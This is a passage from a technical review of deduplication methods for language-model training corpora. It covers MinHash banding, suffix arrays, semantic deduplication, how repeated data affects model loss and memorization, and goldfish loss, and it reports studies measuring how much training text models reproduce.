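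The two methods often flag the same documents. Of the documents that MinHash removed from C4, 77% also contained a repeated 50-token passage. But in LM1B, 90% of the documents are shorter than 50 tokens, so the suffix array can't match them even when they are identical. Lee and colleagues also found that 4.6% of C4's validation documents and 14.35% of RealNews's had a near-duplicate in the training set. Anyone who used those documents as matched controls would be treating text the model had seen as unseen.

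Building the suffix array for the 350 gigabytes of C4 took just under 12 hours on a machine with 96 cores, or about 1,000 hours of processor time. Removing the repeated passages took less than an hour more. The array filled 1.5 terabytes of disk, and the corpus had to fit in memory, which is a serious obstacle for collections a hundred times larger.

*Olmo 3* divided its web pages into 56 parts and built an array for each. It raised the minimum length of a repeated passage to 500 bytes, or roughly 80 English words. It removed any longer stretch of text that began and ended with repeated passages and was at least 80% covered by them, including short unique fragments in between, such as the date in a template. This step removed 14% of the remaining text.

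A minimum of 500 bytes leaves many repeated passages in the training data, including ones long enough for a standard extraction test, which checks for 50 tokens. The wedding-design passage is about 350 characters long, so this step would miss it unless the text around it also repeated.

### MinHash for near-duplicates

Builders of most large corpora use MinHash to find documents that differ by small edits. MinHash estimates Jaccard similarity without comparing the full texts, and locality-sensitive hashing selects which documents to compare.

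The program breaks each document into overlapping sequences of words or characters, called shingles. It then applies a hash function to every shingle and keeps only the smallest result for each document. Suppose two documents have 21 distinct shingles between them and share 11. Each of the 21 is equally likely to produce the smallest hash. If a shared shingle produces it, both documents have the same minimum, and otherwise they don't. The probability of a match is therefore 11/21, which is also the documents' Jaccard similarity.

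One match reveals very little, so the program repeats the procedure with many hash functions. The list of minimums is the document's signature. The program estimates how similar two documents are from the share of positions where their signatures agree. A signature of 112 numbers can represent a document of any length.

Comparing every pair of signatures would still take too long. The program therefore divides each signature into bands of several numbers and groups documents that agree on every number in at least one band. These documents become candidate pairs, and the program never compares the others. If two documents have similarity $S$, the probability that they agree on a band of $b$ numbers is $S^b$. With $r$ bands, the probability that they agree on at least one is

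$$P = 1 - (1 - S^b)^r$$

Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC-Math*, used 20 bands of 13 hashes to deduplicate a corpus of mathematical web pages at the chip company NVIDIA, with a target similarity of 0.8. For a pair at exactly 0.8, each band matches with a probability of $0.8^{13}$, or about 0.055, so

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.055)^{20} \approx 0.68$$

The setting misses about a third of pairs at its target similarity. It catches only 18% of pairs at a similarity of 0.7 but 99.7% at 0.9. The usual rule of thumb puts a setting's threshold at $(1/r)^{1/b}$, which is 0.79 here. The curve is steep at that point, so the setting still misses many pairs just above the threshold.

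Other builders have chosen settings that catch more pairs at a similarity of 0.8. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which combines several multilingual web corpora, uses 14 bands of 8 hashes. The table gives the share of pairs that become candidates under the formula.

| Setting | Similarity 0.6 | Similarity 0.7 | Similarity 0.8 | Similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues: 20 bands of 13 | 3% | 18% | 68% | 99.7% |
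| *Olmo 3*, web pages: 26 bands of 11 | 9% | 41% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| *Mix, MinHash, and Match*: 14 bands of 8 | 21% | 56% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Lee and colleagues: 450 bands of 20 | 2% | 30% | 99.5% | nearly 100% |

The last setting has the sharpest cut-off, but it needs 9,000 hashes per document, compared with 112 to 286 for the others. Even so, Lee and colleagues estimate that running it on C4 used 41.5 kilowatt-hours, less than 1% of the energy needed to train one of their 1.5-billion-parameter models on the deduplicated data.

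Missed matches matter most for pairs and small groups. In a group of ten documents that all have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, a document goes undetected only if its matches with all nine others are missed. Even with 20 bands of 13, the probability of this would be $0.32^9$, or less than 1 in 20,000, if the misses were independent. Large groups, which carry the greatest risk of memorization, are therefore much easier to find than isolated pairs.

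#### Shingle length

A similarity threshold of 0.8 is stricter with longer shingles. Suppose an editor replaces every tenth word in a long text, and every word has five letters. If no shingle recurs within the text, the two versions have a similarity of 0.33 with the five-word shingles used by Lee and colleagues, 0.36 with the 24-character shingles used by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, and 0.74 with the five-character shingles used in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*.

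Short texts are also harder to match. The two versions of the 20-word sentence with one changed word score 0.52, so the setting with 20 bands of 13 would catch the pair only about once in 200 tries.

#### Checking the candidates

Banding also produces false positives, since some dissimilar documents will agree on a band by chance. Khan and colleagues accepted the candidates as duplicates without further checks. Lee and colleagues calculated the true Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair. If it was above 0.8, they counted the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, and treated the pair as duplicates only if these edits came to less than 20% of the longer text's length.

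Checks that need less computation are less exact. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* estimates similarity from the 112 hashes already in the signature. At a true similarity of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.04, so the estimate for a pair near the threshold can fall on either side of it. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), about a model for the energy industry, describes a shortcut for large buckets in which the software picks about 10% of the documents as anchors and compares the rest only with those. About four in five pairs in a large bucket contain no anchor, and the software can link these pairs only if both documents match the same anchor.

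#### Clusters and the copy to keep

Most pipelines then join matching pairs into clusters. If document A matches B, and B matches C, all three end up in the same cluster, even when A and C have little in common. Long chains of matches can group very different pages, and keeping only one of them would delete unique text. Shared boilerplate makes such chains more likely. In C4, most of the clusters Lee and colleagues found were pairs, but one contained 250,933 documents.

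*Olmo 3* dealt with this by checking the clusters again. In clusters with fewer than 500 documents, it calculated the similarity of every pair. For larger clusters, it ran MinHash again with 200 bands of 31 hashes, which links only 18% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8 but almost all pairs with a similarity of 0.9. This protects unrelated pages from deletion, but it applies a stricter definition of a duplicate to the most heavily copied text.

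Pipelines also differ in which copy they keep. *Olmo 3* keeps the most recently crawled version, which seems sensible when publishers correct pages or remove personal details. DataTrove, an open-source tool, keeps a random document from each cluster by default. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, uses a modified version of DataTrove that records the size of each cluster, so that developers can later repeat some documents. Recording this is good practice even if no documents are repeated, because the deduplicated corpus doesn't show how many copies each page had. When Lee and colleagues found copies in both the training data and the test data, they removed the training copy.

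#### SimHash for scanned books

Scanned text contains recognition errors that make exact paragraph matching unreliable. *Institutional Books* (2026), a pipeline for scanned books in many languages, uses SimHash, which gives each paragraph a 128-bit fingerprint. SimHash hashes every shingle (a short, overlapping piece of the text) to 128 bits, then sets each bit of the fingerprint to the value most common at that position among the hashes. A few misread letters change only a few shingles, so the fingerprints of two copies of a paragraph differ in only a few bits.

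The program again uses bands to avoid comparing every pair. For example, if it splits each fingerprint into eight bands, any two fingerprints that differ in at most seven bits must have at least one identical band. The program then counts the differing bits in each pair that shares a band. This is very fast, but a fingerprint holds much less information about a text than a MinHash signature of several hundred numbers.

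### Corpora that keep growing

Common Crawl publishes new pages throughout the year, and anyone adding them to a training corpus has to compare them with everything already there. Standard MinHash pipelines slow down as the corpus grows because the groups of documents they have to search grow too. When Bore and colleagues added documents in batches to a standard pipeline from IBM, its speed on LM1B fell from 7,823 documents per second to 139 as the collection approached 30 million documents.

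The FOLD system keeps documents in a graph that links each one to similar ones. To check a new document, it starts at one point in the graph and keeps moving to documents more similar to the new one until it uses up a fixed search budget. If it finds a document whose similarity to the new one is above the threshold, it discards the new one. Otherwise, it adds the new one to the graph.

This didn't work with ordinary MinHash similarity. Most documents have almost nothing in common. Many neighbours therefore had the same low score, and the search had no basis for choosing which one to follow. Bore and colleagues converted each signature into a row of 4,096 bits, with each of its 112 numbers setting one bit to 1. Sometimes two different numbers set the same bit, which adds small random differences to the scores and breaks the ties. These collisions are too rare to create false matches, because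 two unrelated documents share about three bits, while a similarity of 0.7 requires about 91.

With ordinary MinHash scores, the graph search found 10% to 82% of the near-duplicates in four corpora of about 30 million documents each, while FOLD found 94% to 97%. These are percentages of the near-duplicates that the IBM pipeline found, because comparing all pairs would have taken too long. In a sample of 3 million pages where Bore and colleagues compared all pairs, the IBM pipeline found 92% of the near-duplicates in two hours. If it did equally well in the larger Common Crawl collection, FOLD's 97% there could be as little as 89% of all the near-duplicates.

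FOLD processed between 220 and 551 documents per second at that size, and its speed stayed fairly steady as the collections grew. Even at 551 per second, one machine would take three weeks to process a billion documents.

In LSHBloom, Khan and colleagues instead store each band in its own Bloom filter. A new document counts as a duplicate if any of its bands is already in the corresponding filter. On 39 million academic papers, LSHBloom was 12 times as fast as a standard MinHash index and used an eighteenth of the disk space. Khan and colleagues estimate that a standard index for 5 billion documents would take up 277 terabytes. But the builder has to set the size of the filters in advance, and Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026) confirmed in *PUFFER* that false positives increase once the corpus outgrows the filters.

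PUFFER instead stores the bands as sorted lists on disk, so a program can look up an entry quickly without loading the whole list. It needed 128 bytes per document and indexed a billion documents in about 1.75 hours, not counting the time to calculate the signatures. A standard index exceeded the 900-gigabyte memory limit at about 174 million documents. A graph index with the same settings as FOLD's exceeded it at 449 million. Yang and colleagues built this graph index as a stand-in because FOLD's code was not yet public.

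Zyphra, the AI company that developed PUFFER, ran the speed comparisons itself, using artificial data. It also ran the full process on 2.5 billion real documents, which took about five hours on eight machines, and it uses PUFFER for a corpus of more than 30 billion documents.

Incremental systems have a drawback when a builder has to withdraw a dataset, for example after a copyright complaint. PUFFER can delete the dataset from its index, but this doesn't restore documents that it rejected as copies of the withdrawn ones. To recover them, the builder has to reprocess the datasets added after the withdrawn one.

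### Embeddings for similar meanings

Every method so far depends on shared wording. Semantic deduplication instead compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network calculates from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, with a value of 1 when they are the same.

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) developed the standard procedure, *SemDeDup*, at Meta. They calculated an embedding for each document, sorted the embeddings into 11,000 clusters and compared all pairs within each cluster. When a group of documents exceeded a chosen similarity, they kept the one farthest from the cluster's centre and removed the rest. For a collection of 440 million images, clustering reduced the number of comparisons from about 190 quadrillion to under 5 trillion. But the program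 never compares copies that fall into different clusters.

Embeddings can find copies that MinHash misses. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that cosine similarity usually separated rewritten versions of programming and reasoning problems from other problems better than Jaccard similarity or other measures of shared wording did. *D4* (2023) applied SemDeDup to already deduplicated web text and still removed dense clusters of near-identical content, much of it from templates.

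Embeddings can also prevent some wrong deletions. *Fine-T2I* (2026) describes a set of prompts for image generators, many of which shared a sentence structure but asked for different pictures. MinHash could have removed these as near-duplicates, so *Fine-T2I* used embeddings with a cosine threshold of 0.8 instead, which left about 5.6 million prompts.

Matching documents by meaning is difficult because similarity has no natural cut-off. Abbas and colleagues' method matched copies of the same image with different margins or colours at the strictest thresholds, and also matched different photographs of similar objects at looser ones. The equivalent error in text would be to delete one of two independent reports on the same event. *Soft Contamination* used a language model to judge whether pairs with high cosine similarity were really the same problem.

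A threshold chosen for one embedding model also can't be reused for another, because each model spreads texts out differently. An embedding of a whole page mostly reflects its main subject, so two long pages on different subjects won't match just because both give Dr Keller's new address. Semantic deduplication of documents can therefore leave a repeated personal detail in place.

This method also takes much more computation because a neural network has to process every document. NVIDIA's documentation for its data preparation software lists graphics processors as a requirement for this step. Builders who use this method therefore usually have good reason to run the methods that need less computation first.

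### Choosing a combination

No single method covers every kind of copy.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document hash | Identical documents | Documents with any change left after normalization | One quick pass over the text |
| Bloom filter | Identical paragraphs or documents | Edited text; also deletes some unique text | One quick pass and about 10 bits per item |
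| Suffix array | Any identical passage above a minimum length | Short passages and passages with frequent edits | Large memory and disk, about 1,000 processor hours for C4 |
| MinHash | Documents with mostly the same wording | Passages shared by different documents, many short texts and some pairs near the threshold | Hundreds of hashes per document and a large index |
| Embeddings | Many rewritten documents | Copies in different clusters and details shared by different documents; may delete independent texts | A neural network run on every document |

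Many recent pipelines use only some of these methods. The published recipe for *Nemotron-CC-Math* uses MinHash, while the one for *CORTEX* uses whole-document hashes. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compared several methods in one pipeline and found that models performed better when their training data was deduplicated with both MinHash and a Bloom filter than with MinHash alone.

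*Olmo 3* describes one of the most thorough published deduplication recipes. Document hashing reduced its web pages to about 12.8 billion, MinHash to 9.8 billion, and the suffix array step to 9.7 billion. For the scientific PDFs in the same corpus, the builders used only MinHash, with a target similarity of 0.75, and it removed 2.3% of them.

A recipe also has to specify which documents to compare with each other. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* pools its sources before deduplication, so it can find pages that appear in more than one source. *Fine PT-PT Web* deduplicates each of its collections separately, which leaves any copies shared between collections.

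The same problem can arise inside a single collection. *Olmo 3* ran document hashing across all its web pages, but for MinHash it divided the pages into 32 parts and searched each part separately. If the pages were assigned to parts at random, two near-duplicates had only a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same part, and a page with 1,000 near-duplicates would still have about 32 left, one in each part. The suffix array step used 56 parts, so boilerplate that occurred in all of them could survive at least 56 times.

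In the experiments with planted book passages, 32 exact copies were enough for a model to recite some passages at length, although that training data was only about a seventieth the size of *Olmo 3*'s. Anyone judging a corpus should therefore ask whether each deduplication step searched all of it, and which method and threshold each step used.

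## How much to remove, and what to do with repeats that stay

Lowering the similarity threshold or widening the scope of a search for duplicates removes more copies, but also more text that the model could have learned from.

Deduplicating a corpus in separate parts instead of as a whole can leave many more duplicates behind. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports the results of running MinHash across the whole of several finished corpora to find what earlier deduplication had left. MinHash found nothing more to remove from RefinedWeb, a web corpus of 968 million documents whose makers had apparently deduplicated it as one collection. It would have removed another 45% of the documents from the paper's own version of RefinedWeb, which had 2 billion documents and had been deduplicated in 16 separate parts.

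Removing them would reduce the risk of memorization, but whether it would also produce a better model is harder to say.

### What repetition costs the model

Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original and deduplicated versions of C4. Removing repeated passages lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by almost 3 points on Wikipedia, even though the model had less text to learn from. Models trained on deduplicated data did worse on validation pages that had near-duplicates in the original training set, but the model trained on the original data could partly rely on memory for those pages.

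In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained a range of models on 100 billion tokens each to measure how much harm repeats can do. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens occurred in text that appeared once, and 10% came from a small set of repeated text. Repeating a large set a few times or a tiny set thousands of times did little damage, but the damage peaked between these extremes. When 0.1% of the data occurred 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model performed about as well as a model half its size.

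Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorizing the repeated text takes up capacity that the model would otherwise use for language in general. Their 800-million-parameter model had a loss of roughly 2.0 per token, and a model half that size had a loss of roughly 2.2. If the larger model memorized the repeated tenth perfectly and became as poor as the smaller one on everything else, its average loss would be

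$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$$

This is slightly below 2.0, so training would favour the exchange even though the model gets worse at predicting new text. The model can't memorize all the repeated documents if there are too many different ones, and memorizing them takes little capacity if there are very few.

Repetition most weakened the models' ability to reuse text from earlier in the same document. When 3% of the training data was repeated the most harmful number of times, models copied a paragraph about as well as models a third of their size, while their overall loss matched that of models only about 15% smaller.

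These models all trained on the same number of tokens regardless of size, which makes the results hard to apply to current training runs. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but increased the number of training tokens with model size, using ratios from 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. They trained six model sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on an already deduplicated corpus of educational web pages. As in the earlier study, 10% of the tokens came from repeated documents. Within each series of runs, they changed only how many times each of those documents occurred, from once to as many as 20,000 times. They tested every model on the same 150 million held-out tokens.

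The loss again peaked at a moderate repeat count, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repeats. Loss falls slowly with extra computation, so even this small rise cancels the benefit of a lot of computation. With 20 tokens per parameter and the worst repeat count, the 344-million-parameter model did only as well as a model trained on unrepeated text with 67% of the computation. Discarding the repeated tenth of the data and training on the rest would have given a better result. For the smallest model, the worst repeat count wasted 19% of the computation.

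For larger models, the most damaging repeated set was larger and repeated fewer times. The worst case was about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens for the smallest model and about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens for the largest. In Chudnovsky and colleagues' fit, the size of the most damaging set grows with the 0.93 power of training computation. That is faster than the amount of training text grows but slightly slower than computation, although they write that the set grows faster than computation.

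If the trend continued, the worst repeat count would be about 7 for an 8-billion-parameter model, and at around 60 billion parameters it would fall below 1, which is impossible. The trend must therefore stop holding at some size below that of the largest current models. Each setting was also run only once, and the conversion to computation depends on a curve fitted to six points. The peak itself is better established, since both studies found it.

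Duplication probably does less harm in real corpora than in these worst cases. Most of the near-duplicate clusters in C4, for example, are pairs, and it would be unusual for a tenth of a corpus to consist of documents with 155 copies each. The experiments also show that benchmark scores are a poor indicator of leakage. A page with 10,000 copies may barely affect a model's general ability, because memorizing the page takes so little capacity, but the model will very likely be able to recite it.

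### Why removing every copy can hurt

While building the FineWeb corpus at Hugging Face, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*) started with 36 trillion tokens from 96 crawls and ran MinHash deduplication across all of them, from the newest crawl to the oldest. This removed up to 90% of the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion of those tokens scored little better than one trained on data with no deduplication, although Hugging Face had expected wider deduplication to produce better models.

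The researchers then trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that the process had kept from a 2013 crawl. They trained another on the text removed from that crawl, which came to 171 billion tokens after they deduplicated it within the crawl. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

A likely reason is that useful pages stay online for years and other sites copy them, while much of the junk appears only once. Deduplicating across crawls cuts a good page from dozens of copies to one but doesn't remove unique junk, so junk makes up a larger share of the result. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each crawl separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens, and the model matched one trained on RefinedWeb. Several milder ways of deduplicating across crawls did no better. The researchers suspect that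 most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing very large clusters of duplicates, and that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 documents can do harm.

This is good evidence that copy counts help indicate quality, but weak evidence that the copies themselves are harmless. The test models trained on about one fifty-seventh of the 20 trillion tokens. A page with one copy in each of the 96 crawls would have appeared fewer than two times on average in their training sample, but a model trained on the whole corpus would be exposed to all 96 copies.

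Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They used different methods to draw 138-billion-token samples from DCLM-baseline, a heavily filtered web corpus that still contained many duplicates, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each sample. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Sample | Average score on 22 tasks | MMLU |
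|---|---|---|
| Groups of copies kept or dropped as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| One copy of each document, then a random sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Random sample of the corpus with its duplicates | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy each of documents that rank high on both copy count and a quality score | 46.1 | 46.0 |

The model trained on many copies of documents did worst. The plain random sample contained few copies because it was small, but documents with many copies were more likely to enter it, and this raised the MMLU score by almost 14 points over the deduplicated sample. The last sample had no repeats and did best. A developer with plenty of text can therefore use copy counts to select documents and train on only one copy of each.

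#### Attribution and rare facts

Lee and colleagues warn that removing repeated strings could delete attributions, which often recur across documents, and leave the attributed content behind. A model might then learn a poem without its author, or a program without its licence. Lee and colleagues also note that some tasks require memorization, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up.

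Removing duplicates is a particular concern for facts that few documents state. If only one page gives the date of a local election, removing extra copies of that page probably makes the date harder to learn, because it appears nowhere else in the training data. But repeating the page is risky because it also makes the exact wording easier to extract. Several independently worded accounts would train the model on the fact with less repetition of any one wording.

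### Repeating good text on purpose

Strict quality filters can leave too little text for a large model, so developers must choose between using worse text and repeating the good text. Fang and colleagues found that ten passes over DCLM-baseline produced better models than one pass over a version of RefinedWeb ten times as large. They had to increase weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero and discourages overfitting. In their 12.6-billion-parameter models, all trained on 252 billion tokens, the average score fell only from 0.550 with one pass to 0.546 with two, 0.539 with five and 0.523 with ten. Without the extra weight decay, the average after ten passes was 0.489.

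In earlier work summarized by Fang and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues found that data can be repeated about four times before it becomes clearly less useful than new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes repeated tokens as still teaching the model something but also causing overfitting. The harm from overfitting grows faster than the number of repeats, and it rises more steeply for larger models and smaller datasets.

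Other developers repeat individual documents. To build its multilingual corpus, Hugging Face reduced each cluster of near-duplicates to one document, then repeated some of those documents according to the size of the original cluster, a step called rehydration. An earlier scheme used hand-picked weights that rose with the number of copies, up to ten repeats for documents with more than 1,000 duplicates. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) argue against such weights because the most heavily copied text tends to be low quality. In most of the languages they checked, their quality filters removed an unusually large share of the documents with no copies and of those with the most copies.

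They therefore gave a weight of 10 to the cluster size with the lowest removal rate, a weight of 1 to sizes with above-average removal rates, and intermediate weights to the rest. Rehydration generally improved benchmark scores. *Fine PT-PT Web* uses weights that rise with cluster size but caps them for very large clusters, which usually contain spam or boilerplate.

Repeated documents that stay in the corpus can still be memorized. A document with a weight of 10 occurs ten times, so four passes over the corpus bring it to 40 exposures. That is more than the 32 copies that let an 8-billion-parameter model reproduce some planted book passages. Lee and colleagues found that a second pass over deduplicated C4 raised the share of generated tokens copied from the training data, from 0.189% to 0.264% after MinHash deduplication and from 0.138% to 0.168% after removal of repeated passages. For the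 model trained on the original C4, which is full of repeats, the share fell from 1.926% to 1.571%, so a second pass doesn't always increase copying.

Training in stages can expose a model to the same document again. *Olmo 3* trains first on 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion that include its highest-quality text from the first stage, and finally on long documents mixed with data from the second stage. A high-quality document can therefore recur near the end of training, when the model has little time to forget it. Checking only the first corpus for duplicates would miss these repeats.

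### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Developers who repeat text can change what the model learns from it. Hans, Wen and colleagues introduced the best-known method, the goldfish loss, in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024). During training, the model reads the whole passage, but the software leaves about one token in every $k$ out of the loss. The model gets no practice in predicting those tokens:

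$$L_{\text{goldfish}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \log f_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

$G_i$ is 0 for tokens left out and 1 for tokens kept, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens kept. When the model later generates the passage, it has to predict each left-out token from general patterns of language. A wrong prediction usually makes the rest of the text diverge from the original. Suppose one in three tokens is left out, and the model assigns a probability of 0.999 to each kept token and 0.95 to each left-out token. It would reproduce 256 tokens with a probability of about 1%, compared with 77% under ordinary training.

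The software must leave out the same tokens in every copy. If it chose one token in four at random each time, the chance of leaving out a particular token in all ten copies of a passage would be about one in a million, and the model would eventually be trained to predict the whole passage. Hans and colleagues therefore decide whether to leave out each token by hashing the tokens just before it, 13 in their recommended setting. The same 13 tokens always lead to the same decision, even in different documents.

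In their harshest test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 articles word for word with ordinary training, and none when they left out one token in four. In a more realistic test, they trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 articles repeated 50 times. When they left out one token in three or four, the models' continuations of the articles were mostly about as close to the originals as those of a model that had never seen the articles.

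Later tests on larger models gave similar results. Xu and colleagues left out only 2% of tokens. They scored 500-token continuations with Rouge-L, which measures how much of the original text appears in the same order and equals 1 for a perfect copy. After training on 128 copies, their ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4 and did about as well as ordinary models on other tasks. *Apertus* (2025), which describes open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, reports that planted book passages scored about 0.18 however often they occurred, no higher than unrelated books.

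#### How much the goldfish loss protects

A 500-token test is generous to this method because so long a passage almost always contains several missing tokens. The probability that a stretch of $n$ tokens contains none is $(1 - 1/k)^n$:

| Tokens left out | 4-token stretch | 50-token stretch | 500-token stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 32% | under 0.0001% | practically zero |
| 1 in 50 | 92% | 36% | 0.004% |

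The method suits books and articles much better than short secrets. At Xu and colleagues' setting, more than a third of the 50-token continuations in a standard extraction test would have no missing tokens. A four-token phone number would be fully exposed to training 92% of the time, and still about a third of the time if one token in four were missing.

Leaving tokens out of the training loss also does not reliably hide whether a text was in the training data. Hans and colleagues tested two membership inference scores, each set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of unseen articles. With the simpler score, they identified over 95% of training articles after ordinary training, but under 10% when one token in three or four was left out. With the other score, which accounts for how compressible a text is, they still identified well over 60%. An attacker who searches through many possible continuations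 can also recover more text, especially when fewer tokens are left out.

Near-duplicates also weaken the protection. If two versions of a text differ by one word, the hash changes for the next 13 positions, and the software may leave out different tokens there. A model that trains on both versions can then learn tokens that were left out of one. Hashing more of the preceding text makes this worse because each edit affects a longer stretch, but hashing too little would prevent the model from learning common phrases.

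The method must also be used from the first time a model sees a text. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes what happened when existing models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters were trained further on Wikipedia text with half of the tokens left out. Exact recitation fell to about the level of text outside the experiment, but it rose slightly in the 405-billion-parameter model, probably because that model had already learned the missing tokens in its original training.

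If a quarter of the tokens are left out of the loss, a model must process 26.7 billion tokens for 20 billion to count toward it. Hans and colleagues suggest applying the method only to high-risk documents or late in training. Applying it to a tenth of the corpus would exclude only 2.5% of all tokens from the loss.

### What to keep, cap or delete

A developer can decide how much to remove based on exposures instead of copies. The number of exposures is the number of copies left after deduplication, multiplied by any deliberate weight and by the number of training passes, plus any occurrences in later training stages. The true number will usually be higher than this estimate because deduplication software misses some copies.

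| Repeated text | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Passwords, medical records and other private details | Delete every copy, since one can be enough to leak |
| Test questions and their answers | Delete every copy from the training data |
| Spam, templates and site boilerplate | Delete all copies, or keep one if the content is useful |
| Ordinary pages that recur across crawls or sites | Keep one copy, and use the recorded count together with a quality score to select pages |
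| High-quality text that a small corpus has to repeat | Cap at about four exposures across all stages |
| Long texts that need more exposures than the cap allows | Leave the same tokens out of the loss in every copy |
| Licences, attributions and famous quotations | Keep wherever the surrounding text needs them |

Four exposures is a sensible starting point because the benefit of repeating text begins to decline at about that number. Xu and colleagues found no exact recitation below eight copies, so four leaves a margin for copies that deduplication missed, but it doesn't prevent membership inference.

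The cap on copies should be lower for larger models. In Hubble, increasing model size eightfold had roughly the same effect as quadrupling the number of copies, so eight exposures in an 8-billion-parameter model might carry about the same risk as two in a 64-billion-parameter model. A larger corpus would dilute the copies and offset some of the added risk, but text in the final training stage should normally appear only once in that stage.

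## What deduplication achieved when models were retrained

The most direct way to test deduplication is to train two similar models, one on the original corpus and one on the deduplicated version, and compare how much training text each reproduces. Researchers found that deduplication reduced this copying by a factor of roughly 10 to 20 on C4 but made almost no difference on the Pile.

### Large reductions on C4

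Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models: one on the original C4, one on a version without near-duplicate documents (found with MinHash), and one on a version without repeated 50-token passages (found with a suffix array). Each model made about two passes over its own version.

The researchers generated 100,000 samples from each model after the first pass and again after the second. They did this once without a prompt and once with each of four kinds of 32-token prompt. A generated token counted as copied if it was part of a 50-token stretch that appeared word for word in the training data. The table gives the share of copied tokens after each pass.

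| Prompt | Original C4 | Near-duplicate documents removed | Repeated passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93%, 1.57% | 0.19%, 0.26% | 0.14%, 0.17% |
| Training text with duplicates | 35.88%, 34.34% | 3.34%, 3.15% | 5.71%, 4.67% |
| Training text without duplicates | 0.42%, 0.41% | 0.42%, 0.41% | 0.22%, 0.23% |
| Held-out text with duplicates in the training data | 16.27%, 15.32% | 1.61%, 1.52% | 0.34%, 0.25% |
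| Held-out text without duplicates | 0.25%, 0.22% | 0.21%, 0.23% | 0.03%, 0.08% |

The often-quoted tenfold reduction comes from the first row, after one training pass. Removing duplicate documents cut copying by a factor of 10, and removing duplicate passages cut it by a factor of 14. After two passes, the factors were 6 and 9.

Models copied far more when prompted with duplicated training text, and deduplication reduced this copying by a factor of 6 to 11. For these prompts, removing whole documents worked better than removing passages. One likely reason is that pages built from a template can differ every few words, so they share no 50-token passage for the suffix array to find.

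Even after deduplication, the models copied more when prompted with text that had originally had duplicates than when prompted with unique text. After two passes through the training data, the model trained without near-duplicate documents copied about eight times as much, and the model trained without repeated passages copied about 20 times as much. Lee and colleagues suggest that stricter deduplication may be necessary to remove the remaining difference.

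Removing near-duplicate documents did not change the copying rate for prompts from unique training text, as expected, since that text had no extra copies to remove. The 0.42% in that row overstates how well the models remembered those documents, because the copying rate was still 0.25% for prompts from unique text that the original model had never seen.

Lee and colleagues trained only one model of this size on each version of C4. A tenfold gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the smaller differences in the table might be.

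### Rarer copies, but still detectable

Kandpal and colleagues tested two of the same models, the one trained on the original C4 and the one trained without repeated passages. They generated a million samples of 256 tokens from each and counted the distinct 400-character strings that came from the training data. The original model produced 1,427,212 of them and the deduplicated model produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

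This drop is larger than the one Lee and colleagues found, perhaps because the strings are about three times as long as a 50-token passage, and long copies should become rare faster than short ones. The two studies also counted differently, since Kandpal and colleagues counted each string once however often the model repeated it.

They then tested whether an attacker could tell copied strings from new ones, using 25,000 copied and 25,000 new strings from each model. All three of their membership inference scores compare the model's perplexity on a string with a measure of how easy the string is to predict.

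| Measure of how easy the string is | AUC, original C4 | AUC, repeated passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Its length after compression | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| The same model's perplexity on a lowercase version | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| The perplexity of a different model, the smallest GPT-2 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The comparison with a different model worked almost as well after deduplication. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that this method comes closer to measuring what a model learned from a particular text, and a model can learn from a text that has no duplicates. They also point out that the original and deduplicated models copied different strings. The few that the deduplicated model reproduced may have been unusual and therefore easier to recognize.

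An attack with the same AUC is less useful against the deduplicated model, because copied strings are much rarer in that model's output. Suppose a score catches 60% of copied strings and wrongly flags 0.1% of new ones. If one string in 1,000 is copied, about 38% of the flagged strings will be real training text. If only one in 20,000 is copied, the share falls to about 3%, and the attacker has to sort through many more false alarms to find each copied string.

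### Passages with very many copies, or only one

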